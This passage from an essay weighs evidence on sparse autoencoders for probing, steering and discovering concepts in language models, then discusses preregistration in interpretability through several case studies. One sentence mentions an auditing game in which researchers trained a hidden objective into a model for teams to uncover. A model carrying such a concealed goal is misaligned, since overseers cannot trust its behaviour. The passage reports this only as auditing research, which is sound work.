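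With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. They expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, so they tried cutting the training data to as few as two examples and, separately, making one class as rare as 5%. SAEs brought no meaningful average improvement in either case. They also flipped up to half of the training labels. This made the validation data unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage for the SAE probe.

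They also trained probes on eight tasks and tested them on altered prompts, where logistic regression usually performed better than the SAE probe. In one task, a latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, because it didn't activate on the French phrase.

The researchers worked at the layer where the baselines did best, which favoured the baselines. But they also picked the SAE settings with the best average test scores, which gave the SAEs a small unearned advantage.

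An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAEs on a single dataset. That study used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni's group used only the last token. When the group tried the Anthropic approach on 60 datasets, the share on which SAEs beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The group then gave the baselines a better way to use the whole text, and the share fell to 8.7%. In a blog post about the paper, its lead authors wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

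Kantamneni and colleagues called probing performance a proxy and conceded that even a model's true concepts might help a probe only a little. Their result is strong evidence that adding current SAEs to a set of good classifiers doesn't improve classification, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs describe the model correctly.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on two sizes of Gemma 2, using two layers in each. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the methods that needed labelled data received 144 of these texts per concept. Some of the test texts were deliberately difficult, for example using a related word in a different sense.

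For steering, a language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three qualities: whether it included the concept ($c$), whether it followed the user's instruction ($i$) and whether it was fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. A model that just repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore gets nothing, and neither does one that answers well without mentioning the bridge.

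The table gives averages over the four layers. Difference in means takes the average activations of texts with the concept and subtracts the average activations of texts without it. ReFT-r1, which Wu's group introduced in the same paper, learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
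|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but did worse than the SAE at steering. A defender of SAEs could therefore cite steering as a task where the SAE beat the probe, but would also have to mention that prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE on that task.

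Taking the concepts from the SAE's own labels can put the SAE at a disadvantage. If a label is wrong, the SAE has to use a latent that responds to something else, while the other methods learn from texts that fit the label. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor automatic labels explained at least part of the SAEs' bad performance. For detection, their data suggest that the labels explain most of it, since choosing the latent with the training texts rather than by its label closed about 90% of the gap to the best method. Choosing the latent this way didn't improve steering at all, so a latent that recognises a concept well isn't necessarily good at producing it.

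### Does sparse probing test the dictionary?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusions the DeepMind team drew from its probing experiments. He argued that sparse probes might generalise no better than ordinary ones even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. He thought the arguments for expecting better generalisation were fairly weak.

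Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that people had originally hoped for a complete decomposition into crisp concepts, which should have done better. He would have been happy with SAEs that came close to the linear probe, but the size of the gap suggested to him that they had not found the right concepts. He added that developers need to detect harmful intent in practice, and that it counts against SAEs if linear probes can do this and SAEs can't.

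Marks raised his objection after the result, so it fails the timing criterion. But his argument doesn't depend on whether SAEs won. The DeepMind team and Kantamneni's group had expressed much the same doubt, and a win for SAEs wouldn't have proved that the dictionary was complete either. The size of the gap doesn't refute his objection, because even a perfect dictionary can lose by a lot when a concept has many parts. The experiment with reconstructed activations is better evidence for Nanda's side. It didn't restrict the probe to a few latents, so Marks's objection doesn't apply, and he accepted that poor reconstruction should count against SAEs specifically.

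His reply also doesn't make SAEs look more useful. He thought that when obvious methods from outside interpretability beat SAEs at a task, researchers should nearly always conclude that interpretability as a whole is less needed than they had believed. He counted linear probes among those outside methods when people use them only as classifiers. Someone who only wanted to defend SAEs would be unlikely to argue this.

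Marks also said that a fair test would let people who understand the latents decide which ones a probe may use. He and his colleagues had already done a version of this on the profession task behind SAEBench's SCR score. They removed the latents that seemed to represent gender, and they didn't need any examples labelled by gender to do it.

Kantamneni and colleagues had already published something close to the test Marks proposed. They took three tasks on which SAE probes did poorly when the prompts changed, had a language model rank eight latents by relevance, and dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while on the third all eight latents seemed necessary. The gains were much smaller than the losses from changing the prompts. This is modest evidence against SAEs, since it covers only three tasks and no person examined the latents.

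Marks acknowledged another researcher's finding that deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well on the profession task. He said this made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder tasks. He still thought interpretability was almost the only technique that could remove an unwanted cue when no labelled data isolate it. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this situation would arise in practice if developers put enough effort into creating the data. Marks partly meets the failure criterion because he named a fair test and lowered his confidence when his evidence weakened, but he didn't say what result would make him give up the broader claim.

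A commenter in the same discussion proposed a more direct test, which was to predict something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it. The model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the benchmark's, so an SAE that had found the model's own concept could lose to a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. SAEs could still lose on the proposed test, but the loss could not be blamed on labels that described the wrong concept.

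### Discovering unknown concepts

The dates partly support Peng and colleagues, who defend SAEs as tools for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones. AxBench appeared in January 2025. A study of hypothesis generation followed in early February, led by Rajiv Movva, one of the position paper's two lead authors. Kantamneni's study appeared later that month, and the DeepMind post in March. The SAE failures in those last two studies were therefore not Movva's reason for turning to discovery. However, he and Peng drew the distinction between known and unknown concepts afterwards, when they already knew which results it had to separate.

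The distinction separates three kinds of failure from two kinds of success. SAEs had lost at detecting concepts, steering towards them and making a model unlearn them, but had done well at generating hypotheses and at tracing how a language model produces an answer. A distinction that assigned these five results to two groups at random would separate the successes from the failures one time in 16. Someone who considered eleven such distinctions would have about an even chance of finding one that did. That the distinction fits all five results is therefore weak evidence by itself.

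Peng and colleagues also give reasons that don't depend on the fit. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a linear probe starts with an advantage in detection. Developers train language models to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat at steering. But neither probing nor prompting can easily list concepts that nobody has thought of. Mistakes also matter less in discovery. If an SAE leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers, they can label the headlines themselves and check. A latent that misses half of the protest headlines would be a bad detector, but it could still help them find a correct hypothesis.

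Movva and colleagues trained SAEs on text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise whole texts). They selected latents that predicted an outcome, such as how many people engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe each one. They compared the resulting hypotheses with ones from prompting a language model, topic models, short word sequences, and the embeddings without an SAE. The SAE produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. SAEs could have done worse in this comparison, so the result is good evidence that they help people find patterns in text, though it isn't evidence that they reveal how a language model works.

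In the other main success, which does concern a language model, researchers at Anthropic used a method closely related to SAEs to study how the model completes a rhyming couplet. Before the model began the second line, a latent for "rabbit" was active, and "rabbit" became the rhyme. The researchers confirmed with further interventions that the model had planned ahead. Peng and colleagues mention no comparison with another method in this case.

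The results are less favourable where researchers have compared SAEs with other ways of discovering something unexpected. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE latents to find problems in two well-known datasets. One contained many ungrammatical sentences labelled as grammatical. In the other, AI texts tended to end with a full stop and human texts with a space, so a classifier could succeed without learning anything about style. They later found that ordinary logistic regression revealed both problems, but by then they knew what to look for, so we can't tell whether they would have found the problems without SAEs. Subhash and Josh also reported that existing SAE tools made the work considerably easier, and thought their baseline might miss an accidental cue that was only the second or third most important.

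An auditing game comes closer to a fair comparison. Teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. Marks, who helped run the game, later said that semantic search was a good baseline. Semantic search finds passages in the training data by meaning instead of exact wording, and doesn't require access to the model's activations. Marks concluded that people could understand training data without interpretability more easily than he had realised. A good baseline isn't necessarily better than an SAE, but the game shows that SAEs have serious competitors for discovering unknowns too.

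Narrowing the claim this way is legitimate, because Peng and colleagues accept the negative results and have an independent argument for the narrower claim. The weakest part of their case is that they don't say what result would count against SAEs as discovery tools. Successes with known concepts wouldn't count against their claim either, since they never rule those out. Researchers could learn more about whether SAEs help with discovery by planting problems in several models and datasets. They would give some teams SAEs and others semantic search and prompting, allow equal time, and count how many problems each team found.

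### Choosing better latents for steering

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, accepted AxBench as a test and changed the method. They observed that some latents mainly detect a pattern in the input, while others mainly influence what the model writes next. Researchers usually choose latents by the texts that activate them, which favours latents that detect patterns.

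They proposed an output score to find latents that affect the model's writing. First, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most strongly promotes. Then they turn the latent up on a neutral prompt and look at the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If $r$ is this token's rank in the vocabulary $V$ and $p$ is its probability, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

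The output score is the increase in $P$ over the unsteered model. In one example, a latent for "hair" had a score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. A latent for "primary" had a score close to zero, and steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school".

Arad and colleagues then removed latents with low output scores and ran AxBench's steering test on the larger Gemma model. They took the scores for the rival methods from the AxBench paper.

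| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run with all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The rating formula stayed the same, but the average seems to cover fewer concepts. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept. In a separate experiment with randomly chosen latents, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. The filtered scores therefore measure how well SAEs steer towards concepts for which they have a suitable latent, while the other methods' scores cover all 500 concepts. The filter is defensible in that it doesn't use the AxBench ratings and a user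 could apply it before trying to steer. A fair comparison would score the other methods on the same reduced set of concepts.

Much of the improvement also appeared before any filtering. The new run with all latents accounts for about three quarters of the total gain over the original result at layer 31, and a little under a third at layer 20. Arad and colleagues suggest they may have drawn different instructions or that the language model's ratings may be unstable. Either could also have changed the rival methods' scores, but Arad and colleagues did not rerun those methods. Their claim that SAEs beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31 is therefore based on a new SAE run and an old ReFT-r1 run. They also say SAEs reached 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20, but this figure matches a comparison with LoRA, and the figure for ReFT-r1 is 87%.

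Choosing latents by their effect on the output is a legitimate improvement, because the rating formula already existed and there is a good causal argument for choosing them this way. But Arad and colleagues also partly changed the metric by dropping concepts, and readers can't tell from the published averages how much each change contributed.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) also kept the formula but replaced the concepts. They matched latents with the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of these sites, the SAEs steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, though still worse than prompting. But prompting also scored higher than before, possibly because tags like "baseball" are simpler than Neuronpedia's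 labels. Part of the SAEs' improvement may therefore come from easier concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer and also tested it on another, to guard against choices that would inflate their results. They also tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia labels, and the scores were about as low as in AxBench. This supports the original result and makes the higher scores in Arad's unfiltered run harder to explain. Removing the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference, which casts some doubt on its importance. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (2026)* reports that choosing latents by the highest statistical scores alone is still not the best approach, so researchers haven't settled how to choose them.

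Together, these studies make it likely that some latents steer well and that researchers can identify many of them beforehand. They don't show that an SAE has a good latent for whatever concept a user names, which is closer to what AxBench tested. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow prompts. That matters if the question is whether a latent's label is accurate, but someone who only wants a model to talk about baseball is still better off prompting it.

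### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

In December 2025 the DeepMind team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and proposed to judge its work in general by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand for a goal that matters in AI safety. This changed the team's goal, and it did not favour the team's earlier methods, because SAEs had been losing to linear probes on such tasks. To defend those methods, the team could have kept judging SAEs by reconstruction at a given sparsity. Newer designs were still improving on that measure, but Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in probing across eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024.

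Smith and colleagues had already argued for the change in the team's March post, on the grounds that if SAEs will one day help with ambitious goals, they should let researchers do something new today. Marks similarly argued that if interpretability as a whole is ever going to be useful, even vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. Subhash and Josh also wanted to see more successful applications, but they were more cautious, pointing out that many great scientific advances took years to become useful.

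Critics object that proxy tasks replace understanding with usefulness. For example, the linear probe solved the harmful-intent task almost perfectly without explaining how the model represents harm. If only the score matters, nobody has a reason to investigate further. Smith and colleagues also warned that a method may do well on such a task for reasons its inventors haven't understood. The team can reasonably decide that it cares more about usefulness, but its results on proxy tasks then provide little evidence for or against the older claim that SAEs find the concepts a model uses.

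Better tasks would reduce the conflict. Predicting a model's refusals or uncovering a hidden objective should be easier for someone who understands the model. But it is hard to know in advance whether a task requires understanding. For example, removing gender from the profession classifier seemed to require it until somebody tried deleting the gendered words, which worked.

The other objection is that researchers will overfit to the proxy. In Kantamneni's main comparison, SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. A team that tried a hundred datasets would expect to find about two on which SAEs looked better, and could publish one of them as its proxy task. Kantamneni's group suspected that the dataset in Anthropic's earlier study was of this kind, but couldn't check without access to it.

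A team can protect itself by developing a method on one task and testing it once on another that represents the same goal. The DeepMind team did something similar when it reserved two jailbreaks for the final test, but it then used those prompts to compare several ways of retraining its SAEs. This did little harm, because the differences were small and the team used the quickest way. But if researchers keep using the same reserved prompts to choose between methods, the prompts gradually become training data, and the researchers have to write new ones.

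## Preregistration in interpretability research

Besides reserving prompts for a final test, a preregistered plan fixes in advance the hypothesis, the metric and the score that would count as failure. In the disputes over saliency maps, attention weights and SAEs, people mostly argued about those three choices after seeing the results. A few interpretability researchers now write such plans, and their studies show which parts are hard to get right.

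### Writing a hypothesis that can fail

Leavitt and Morcos showed how to write a hypothesis worth preregistering, though they did not call for preregistration. Their example starts with the claim that neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves, are the foundation of how a network functions. Nobody can test this claim, because nobody has specified how the network would differ if it were false. A slightly better version predicts that researchers will find such neurons. That prediction could turn out false, but even if it is true, the neurons might not do anything important.

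The next version predicts that switching the neurons off will lower the network's accuracy. The final version adds that accuracy should fall on images containing the feature, such as round objects for curve neurons, and should fall further for neurons that respond more selectively. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread over many neurons. If so, removing a direction for curves should lower accuracy more than removing single neurons. By this standard, the claim that Lexicon finds the concepts a model uses is still at the first stage.

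van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed preregistration for natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. When they searched the field's main archive, they found four papers that mentioned it, two of which shared a preregistration of their own. They drafted questions for researchers to answer before an experiment, about the hypothesis, the measure, the parameter settings, the data and the analysis. They also suggested questions for error analysis, in which researchers read through a system's mistakes. Researchers would write down which mistakes they expect and how they will choose the outputs to read. An interpretability team could similarly say how it will choose the latents in its figures.

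One objection to preregistration is that researchers learn what to ask by looking at data. Gelman and Loken had written of their own applied work that "our most important hypotheses could never have been formulated ahead of time", and van Miltenburg and colleagues agreed that this holds for language processing too. They suggested exploring freely and then confirming a finding on a new test set, or preregistering only the part of a study in which people judge the outputs. They admitted that a dishonest researcher could write several preregistrations and show only one, or register a study after running it.

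They also argued for registered reports, in which reviewers would see the design before anyone paid for an expensive training run. Researchers could then take their time without fear that someone else would publish first. They knew of no journal in their field that offered the format.

### A probe that failed its sealed test

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether a language model represents an option that it is about to reject. Google's Gemma 4 31B read the rules of a small invented maze and chose one of two routes by answering A or B. Each route led through several named stops to a reward. Sion trained a probe on the activations just before the answer to identify the second stop on the rejected route from six candidates. The probe's answers counted as a success only if they were right for both mazes in a related pair, which independent guesses would achieve one time in 36 (2.8%).

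Sion had already changed the target once, before measuring any activations. The original target was the last stop on the rejected route. In all 300 pilot mazes, this stop had the lowest of the rewards printed in the prompt, so a program could have found it just by picking the smallest number. This was a good reason to change the target, and Sion's decision could not have depended on how well the probe did.

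The plan compared the probe with four baselines and required it to beat all of them, with the lower end of each 95% interval above zero. If fewer than 180 pairs were usable, the verdict would be "insufficient". The strongest baseline used seven features of the text and the model's answer, but no activations. On the development data, the best probe got 3.0% of pairs right and this baseline 15.6%, so Sion had reason to expect a failure. Sion nevertheless froze the probe and ran it once on a sealed test set, which nobody may analyse until the method is final. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 2.0% and the seven-feature baseline 19.5%. The probe beat only the weakest of the four baselines, and Sion recorded the hypothesis as not met.

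Sion then checked whether the probe could have read the information had it been there, using only the development data to test it on stops that the prompt named explicitly. The probe could not reliably identify those either, because it represented each candidate by a fixed code for its name, taken out of context. A simpler probe could read other facts from the same activations, such as which letter the model would choose, with 97% to 100% accuracy. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents the rejected route.

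Sion's follow-up tested the instrument on items whose answers were certainly available, and left the sealed data alone. It changed what people may conclude from the failure, but no result could have turned "not met" into "met". A second attempt at the same test would have run a better probe on the same sealed mazes and reported that the hypothesis had passed after all.

Sion drafted a plan for a new sealed test but cancelled it, because a good score would not have shown that the model represented the rejected route. A new probe, using codes taken from the places where the model reads each name, had identified the rejected stop in 69% of development pairs, which made it tempting to rescue the hypothesis. But a control that worked by elimination scored 82%. There were only two stops at the relevant depth, so identifying the one on the chosen route was enough to infer the other.

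Sion's next design used pairs of mazes in which two stops on the rejected route swapped roles. In one maze the first stop led on to a reward and the second to a dead end, and in the other maze it was the reverse. Sion's first rule counted how often a probe was right in both mazes and assumed a chance rate of 25%. That assumes that the two guesses are independent. Suppose a probe knows nothing but always gives opposite answers in the two mazes. The correct answers are also opposite, so it is right about both or wrong about both, and

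$$P(\text{both right}) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{not} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

In a simulation, such probes met the rule's criterion for success every time. Before collecting the new activations, Sion replaced the rule with a test that compared accuracy in single mazes against 50% and allowed for the dependence.

This time Sion required the probe to pass a check on known information before interpreting its main result. The probe at first identified a known stop only 40% of the time, below the required 80%, so Sion treated the main result as inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, the probe reached 89%. It then identified the continuing stop on the rejected route in 52% of mazes, which is consistent with guessing (p = 0.18). Sion calls this result exploratory and decided against another sealed test because it would have had only about a 35% chance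 of detecting an effect that small.

The weakness is that Sion opened the sealed set after checking that the model could solve the mazes, but without checking that the probe could read a name. Testing the probe on the printed names first would have taken little work and saved the sealed data for a probe that could have succeeded.

### Replacing a metric that failed a control

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) planned such checks and had to replace a metric when a check failed. The study tests whether a model has computed an intermediate value, such as $a+b$, or merely holds copies of $a$ and $b$ from which a probe can work it out. One test compares addition problems with matching subtraction problems. If the model computes the intermediate value, its activations should favour the sum for addition and the difference for subtraction.

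The first version of this test compared the accuracy of probes. Shalev Merin tried it where the answer was known, one token before a model wrote the value down. The model wrote the value correctly 91% of the time, so the value had to be present in the activations, but the test did not detect it. The activations there held so much detail about the two digits that probes could read even random functions of the digits with 99% to 100% accuracy. The sum and the difference both scored near the maximum, so neither could score clearly higher than the other.

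Shalev Merin therefore replaced accuracy with the share of the activations' variance that each value explains, and set the threshold by simulating 420 sets of activations that mixed the digits without computing the value. None came near the threshold, and neither did any of 420 new sets. The new metric also detected computed values in two fresh controls. One was a substitute for a control whose model got only 78% of the problems right, below the 80% the plan required. The metric was already frozen when the substitute was chosen, so Shalev Merin could not adjust it to suit the new control.

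This is a good example of a legitimate metric switch. It came after a bad result, but on a control with a known answer. The explanation for the failure also applies to any method that uses accuracy in this way. The new metric could have failed its own controls, and it later did fail one, when one of a different set of 270 simulations crossed the threshold for that design. A minimum signal size would have excluded that simulation, but Shalev Merin hadn't registered a minimum and so reported that the test did not meet its own standard for avoiding false positives.

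An appendix lists about sixty analyses with their status. "Pre-registered" means that Shalev Merin froze the thresholds before the run. A post hoc analysis is labeled "rule before running" if Shalev Merin wrote down how to read the result before seeing it. Other post hoc analyses have no such rule. Labeling each analysis is more informative than giving the whole paper one badge, but the details matter even for preregistered entries. In one study, the evidence for computation was 0.118, short of the required 0.15. Shalev Merin preregistered the next study with a threshold of 0.025, which the model passed on word problems but failed on bare additions. With the new study's controls, the word problems scored 0.052 on the original scale, so they would have failed the old threshold. The word "preregistered" alone would not show this, but the appendix states that Shalev Merin set the new threshold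 after the first study.

### Rules written minutes before the run

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, studied probes that detect when a model lacks the information to answer a question, and used one to decide when the model should ask the user for more details. They fixed the main comparison, against a model that simply answered, before scoring any run that used the probe. The probe helped in two of four models, hurt in one and made no clear difference in the other, and they called the result negative.

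For each of 13 decision rules, the paper lists when the researchers saved the rule in their code repository and when the first result appeared. For one rule, the times are 11:34 and 11:35. The paper explains that the code was often ready and only the rule remained to be written, and it says the record "establishes order, not independence". The researchers kept the record themselves, so it can't show that nobody had run the code the day before. An author can also set the date on an entry in such a repository. The researchers disclose that they amended one rule before its run, and that they had looked at one model's output before writing the final scoring rules.

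One of the researchers' preregistered rules turned out to be lenient. It was meant to test whether probes for questions that nobody can answer work better on another set of such questions than on maths problems with missing information. Both sets of unanswerable questions contained telltale words, so the researchers removed the effect of these words from the activations. But the rule compared a corrected score with an uncorrected one. By that rule, the prediction held in all six models. When the researchers corrected both scores, it held in four. Reporting only the first result would have followed their plan but misled readers, so they published both counts and left the question open.

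### A question that the data could not answer

Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a small model to follow chains of relations, such as the friend of somebody's teacher. Lam-Muir used a preregistered probe to predict the answer from the model's activations on questions it still got wrong. The probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing among the 40 possible answers and 4.8% for a baseline based on how common each answer was. Lam-Muir reports this as weak evidence that information about the answer is present before the model can use it to answer correctly. "Weak" seems right, because the probe beat the frequency baseline by only 0.8 percentage points.

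Lam-Muir had also planned to track this score through training. But questions were dropped from the test once the model learned to answer them, so each stage would have used a different and probably harder set. A change in the score might have reflected the change in questions. Before collecting the activations, Lam-Muir checked whether any two successive stages shared enough questions to cover all 40 answers, with at least two questions per answer. None of 136 pairs of stages did.

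Lam-Muir had ruled out in advance five ways to get a curve anyway, including smoothing it, moving the probe and accepting fewer questions per answer. The published verdict is "not cleanly evaluable". A plan needs to allow such a verdict, because researchers who can only report success or failure may feel pressed to produce a number that supports neither conclusion.

Another part of the same plan, an automatic rule for describing learning curves, also went wrong. It labelled one curve a gradual climb, although the model never got more than 3 of 40 questions right in any of 1,643 measurements and ended with none right. The rule relied on the curve's highest point, and a long enough series will have a few high points from noise alone. Lam-Muir published the label, explained why it was wrong and based the interpretation on the raw scores. This was better than accepting the rule's label or dropping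 the rule without saying so.

### How far these studies represent the field

These four studies are preprints, and three have a single author. They don't show how common preregistration is in interpretability, or how preregistered studies usually turn out. Researchers who publish a list of their own changed thresholds are probably more careful than most. The negative results also don't show that interpretability methods fail whenever someone tests them properly, since inadequate instruments caused several of the failures.

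The studies show that researchers can preregister work on activations and report the failures. They don't show that preregistration made the research better, because nobody has compared them with similar work done without it. Much of the studies' value came from control experiments, which a team could run without preregistering anything. As far as readers can trust the dates, the dated rules show that the researchers did not choose the controls to suit the main result.

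### What makes registration harder here than in medicine

An interpretability team could easily run an experiment many times in secret, keep the version that worked and then write the preregistration plan. Sion's computing cost about four dollars in total, and the decisive evaluation took 30 seconds. A drug company could hardly do the same, because a trial takes years and involves hospitals.

Models and datasets are usually public before anyone registers an interpretability study. A team that registers a plan for testing SAEs on Gemma 2 may have already used the model for a year and read what others found. The team can also compute the activations at any time, so the date on its plan is weaker evidence that it didn't know the result than the date on a clinical trial protocol, which researchers write before the patients' outcomes exist.

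Exploration also takes up more of the work in interpretability. Nobody could have planned to find a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge without first looking at latents. This isn't a reason to register exploratory work, but researchers have to decide when it ends. Sion did this by splitting the mazes into development and sealed sets. Teams that use the same model, layer and prompts for exploration and confirmation can't really separate the two.

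The hardest problem is that researchers may not know the right metric when they write the plan. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, examined a disagreement among four research groups over whether larger models represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Some groups had compared which items each model places closest together, while others had compared the distances between all the items. For one family of language models, the similarity of all distances rose with model size, with a trend of 0.68, but after a correction for chance agreement the trend was −0.85. Shi and colleagues traced the reversal to picking the best-matching layers before applying the correction. A plan to measure "similarity" without specifying how would have allowed either conclusion.

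They also labelled their tests as preregistered or exploratory, sometimes using both labels within a single finding. In simple artificial models, their preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions of two theorems. Several of those predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

### Which safeguards help

Registering a plan with a third party is the easiest improvement. It shows that the plan existed on a certain date, which a team's own repository can't do convincingly. The team could still have run the experiment before registering the plan.

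*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (Panossian, 2026), a study outside interpretability, tests whether language models write more similar programs when a theory is laid out as explicit instructions instead of ordinary prose. Panossian sealed the plan with independent timestamps, then assigned the versions using random numbers that a US government service published later. Nobody could have tailored the plan to the final assignment, because it didn't exist yet. Panossian could still have rehearsed with other random numbers, but could not have picked a favorable assignment. An interpretability team could choose its test latents in the same way.

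Panossian's rule for success shows that a plan can also be too strict. It required 27 criteria to hold in two analyses for each of two hypotheses, which makes 108 checks. Only 19 passed, so the verdict of "not supported" would have been the same under much milder rules. But suppose that a real effect had a 95% chance of passing each check and that the checks were independent. It would pass all of them with probability

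$$0.95^{108} \approx 0.004.$$

The real checks overlap, which raises this figure. A team that wants to learn from a failure should still work out how often a good method would fail.

A sealed test set protects against tuning a method to the test if somebody else holds it. Sion admits that an administrator could have opened the seal on the mazes. A sealed set also works only once. A held-out model is a stronger safeguard because the team can't have become familiar with its activations, and the best choice is a model that is still unreleased when the team registers its plan. However, a good method may need adjusting for a new model, so a failure could reflect poor settings.

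In a blinded audit, outsiders score the results without knowing which method produced them. Blinding matters most when people or language models judge whether an explanation makes sense. Kamiński and colleagues had eight annotators check their test conversations and found a systematic fault, but the annotators were also co-authors. Independent judges would have been better, though they can't fix a metric that measures the wrong thing.

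The most useful safeguard against disputes over what a test measures is for a team to agree on the metric with its critics beforehand. The two sides know different weaknesses of a test, and once both have accepted it, neither can easily call it unfair. They may still agree on a bad metric, but to reject it later they would need a reason that neither had thought of earlier. If they can't agree, they can run both sides' metrics and state in advance what each combination of results would mean. This is the first safeguard to add to a dated plan, because the disputes over saliency maps, attention and SAEs were mainly about what a test measured.

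### A plan for testing Lexicon

Suppose an SAE produced Lexicon's 50,000 entries, and the team and its critics agree on a new test. They register the following plan with a third party.

The claim is that turning up a randomly chosen latent usually changes the model's output as the label predicts. The plan states that this is narrower than the claim that Lexicon finds the concepts the model uses, and that the 81% on medical advice will still count against the broader claim.

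The team has worked on its first model for months, so it will use the next open model of similar size that a named developer releases. It will train the SAE and label the latents by a procedure it has already frozen, then use a public random number to select 200 latents. For each one, it will have the model continue 20 neutral prompts with the latent turned up by an amount calculated from other latents under a fixed rule.

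A language model from another developer will judge the continuations without being told which method produced them. For each continuation, it will choose the best fit from 20 labels, one correct and 19 from other latents chosen at random. A continuation that only repeats a word counts as wrong. A latent works if the judge picks its label for at least 11 of the 20 continuations.

The critics ask how often a useless latent would pass. If the judge's choices were independent, this would almost never happen. But as in Sion's paired mazes, they may not be. Turning up a latent could push all 20 continuations towards one theme, so a single lucky match could win every time. However, only one label can win 11 of 20 choices. If the latent's effect has nothing to do with its label, the correct label is no more likely to be the winner than any of the others, so

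$$P(\text{useless latent works}) \le \tfrac{1}{20} = 5\%.$$

The argument for the metric is that it tests the directions Lexicon assigns to its latents. Chanin's experiment with a shuffled decoder showed that detection scores do not depend on these directions. The metric also does not score a label on the texts it came from.

The plan includes two controls. The team will repeat the test with a shuffled decoder, and no more than 20 of 200 latents should work. The judge must also recognise the labels at least 80% of the time when the team uses ordinary instructions to get the model to write about them. Otherwise a low score might only mean that the judge is bad at the task.

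As a baseline, the team will use difference-in-means to build a steering direction for each of the same 200 labels, as in AxBench. It will also run the critics' detection test on the new model, with one latent and with 16, and report the scores next to the steering result.

The threshold for success is 140 of the 200 latents. The team has about a 95% chance of reaching it if 75% of all the latents in the dictionary work, but less than a 1% chance if only 60% do. The team and the critics agree on what they can write after each outcome.

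| Outcome | What the team may conclude | What it may not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A control fails | The test was uninformative | That Lexicon passed or failed |
| At least 140 latents work | Most labels predict what turning up the latent does | That Lexicon finds the concepts the model uses, or all of them |
| 101 to 139 work | The measured share, with its margin of error | That the claim is confirmed or refuted |
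| At most 100 work | The claim failed for this procedure and model | That the latents which worked are reliable, until it retests them on new prompts |
| The baseline does better | Lexicon is not the best of the tested ways to steer towards these labels | That its labels are therefore wrong |

If at most 100 latents work, the team must stop making the claim and report the failure in the abstract of its next paper on Lexicon. If at least 140 work and the controls pass, the critics must accept the narrow claim for this model, even if they still doubt the broad one.

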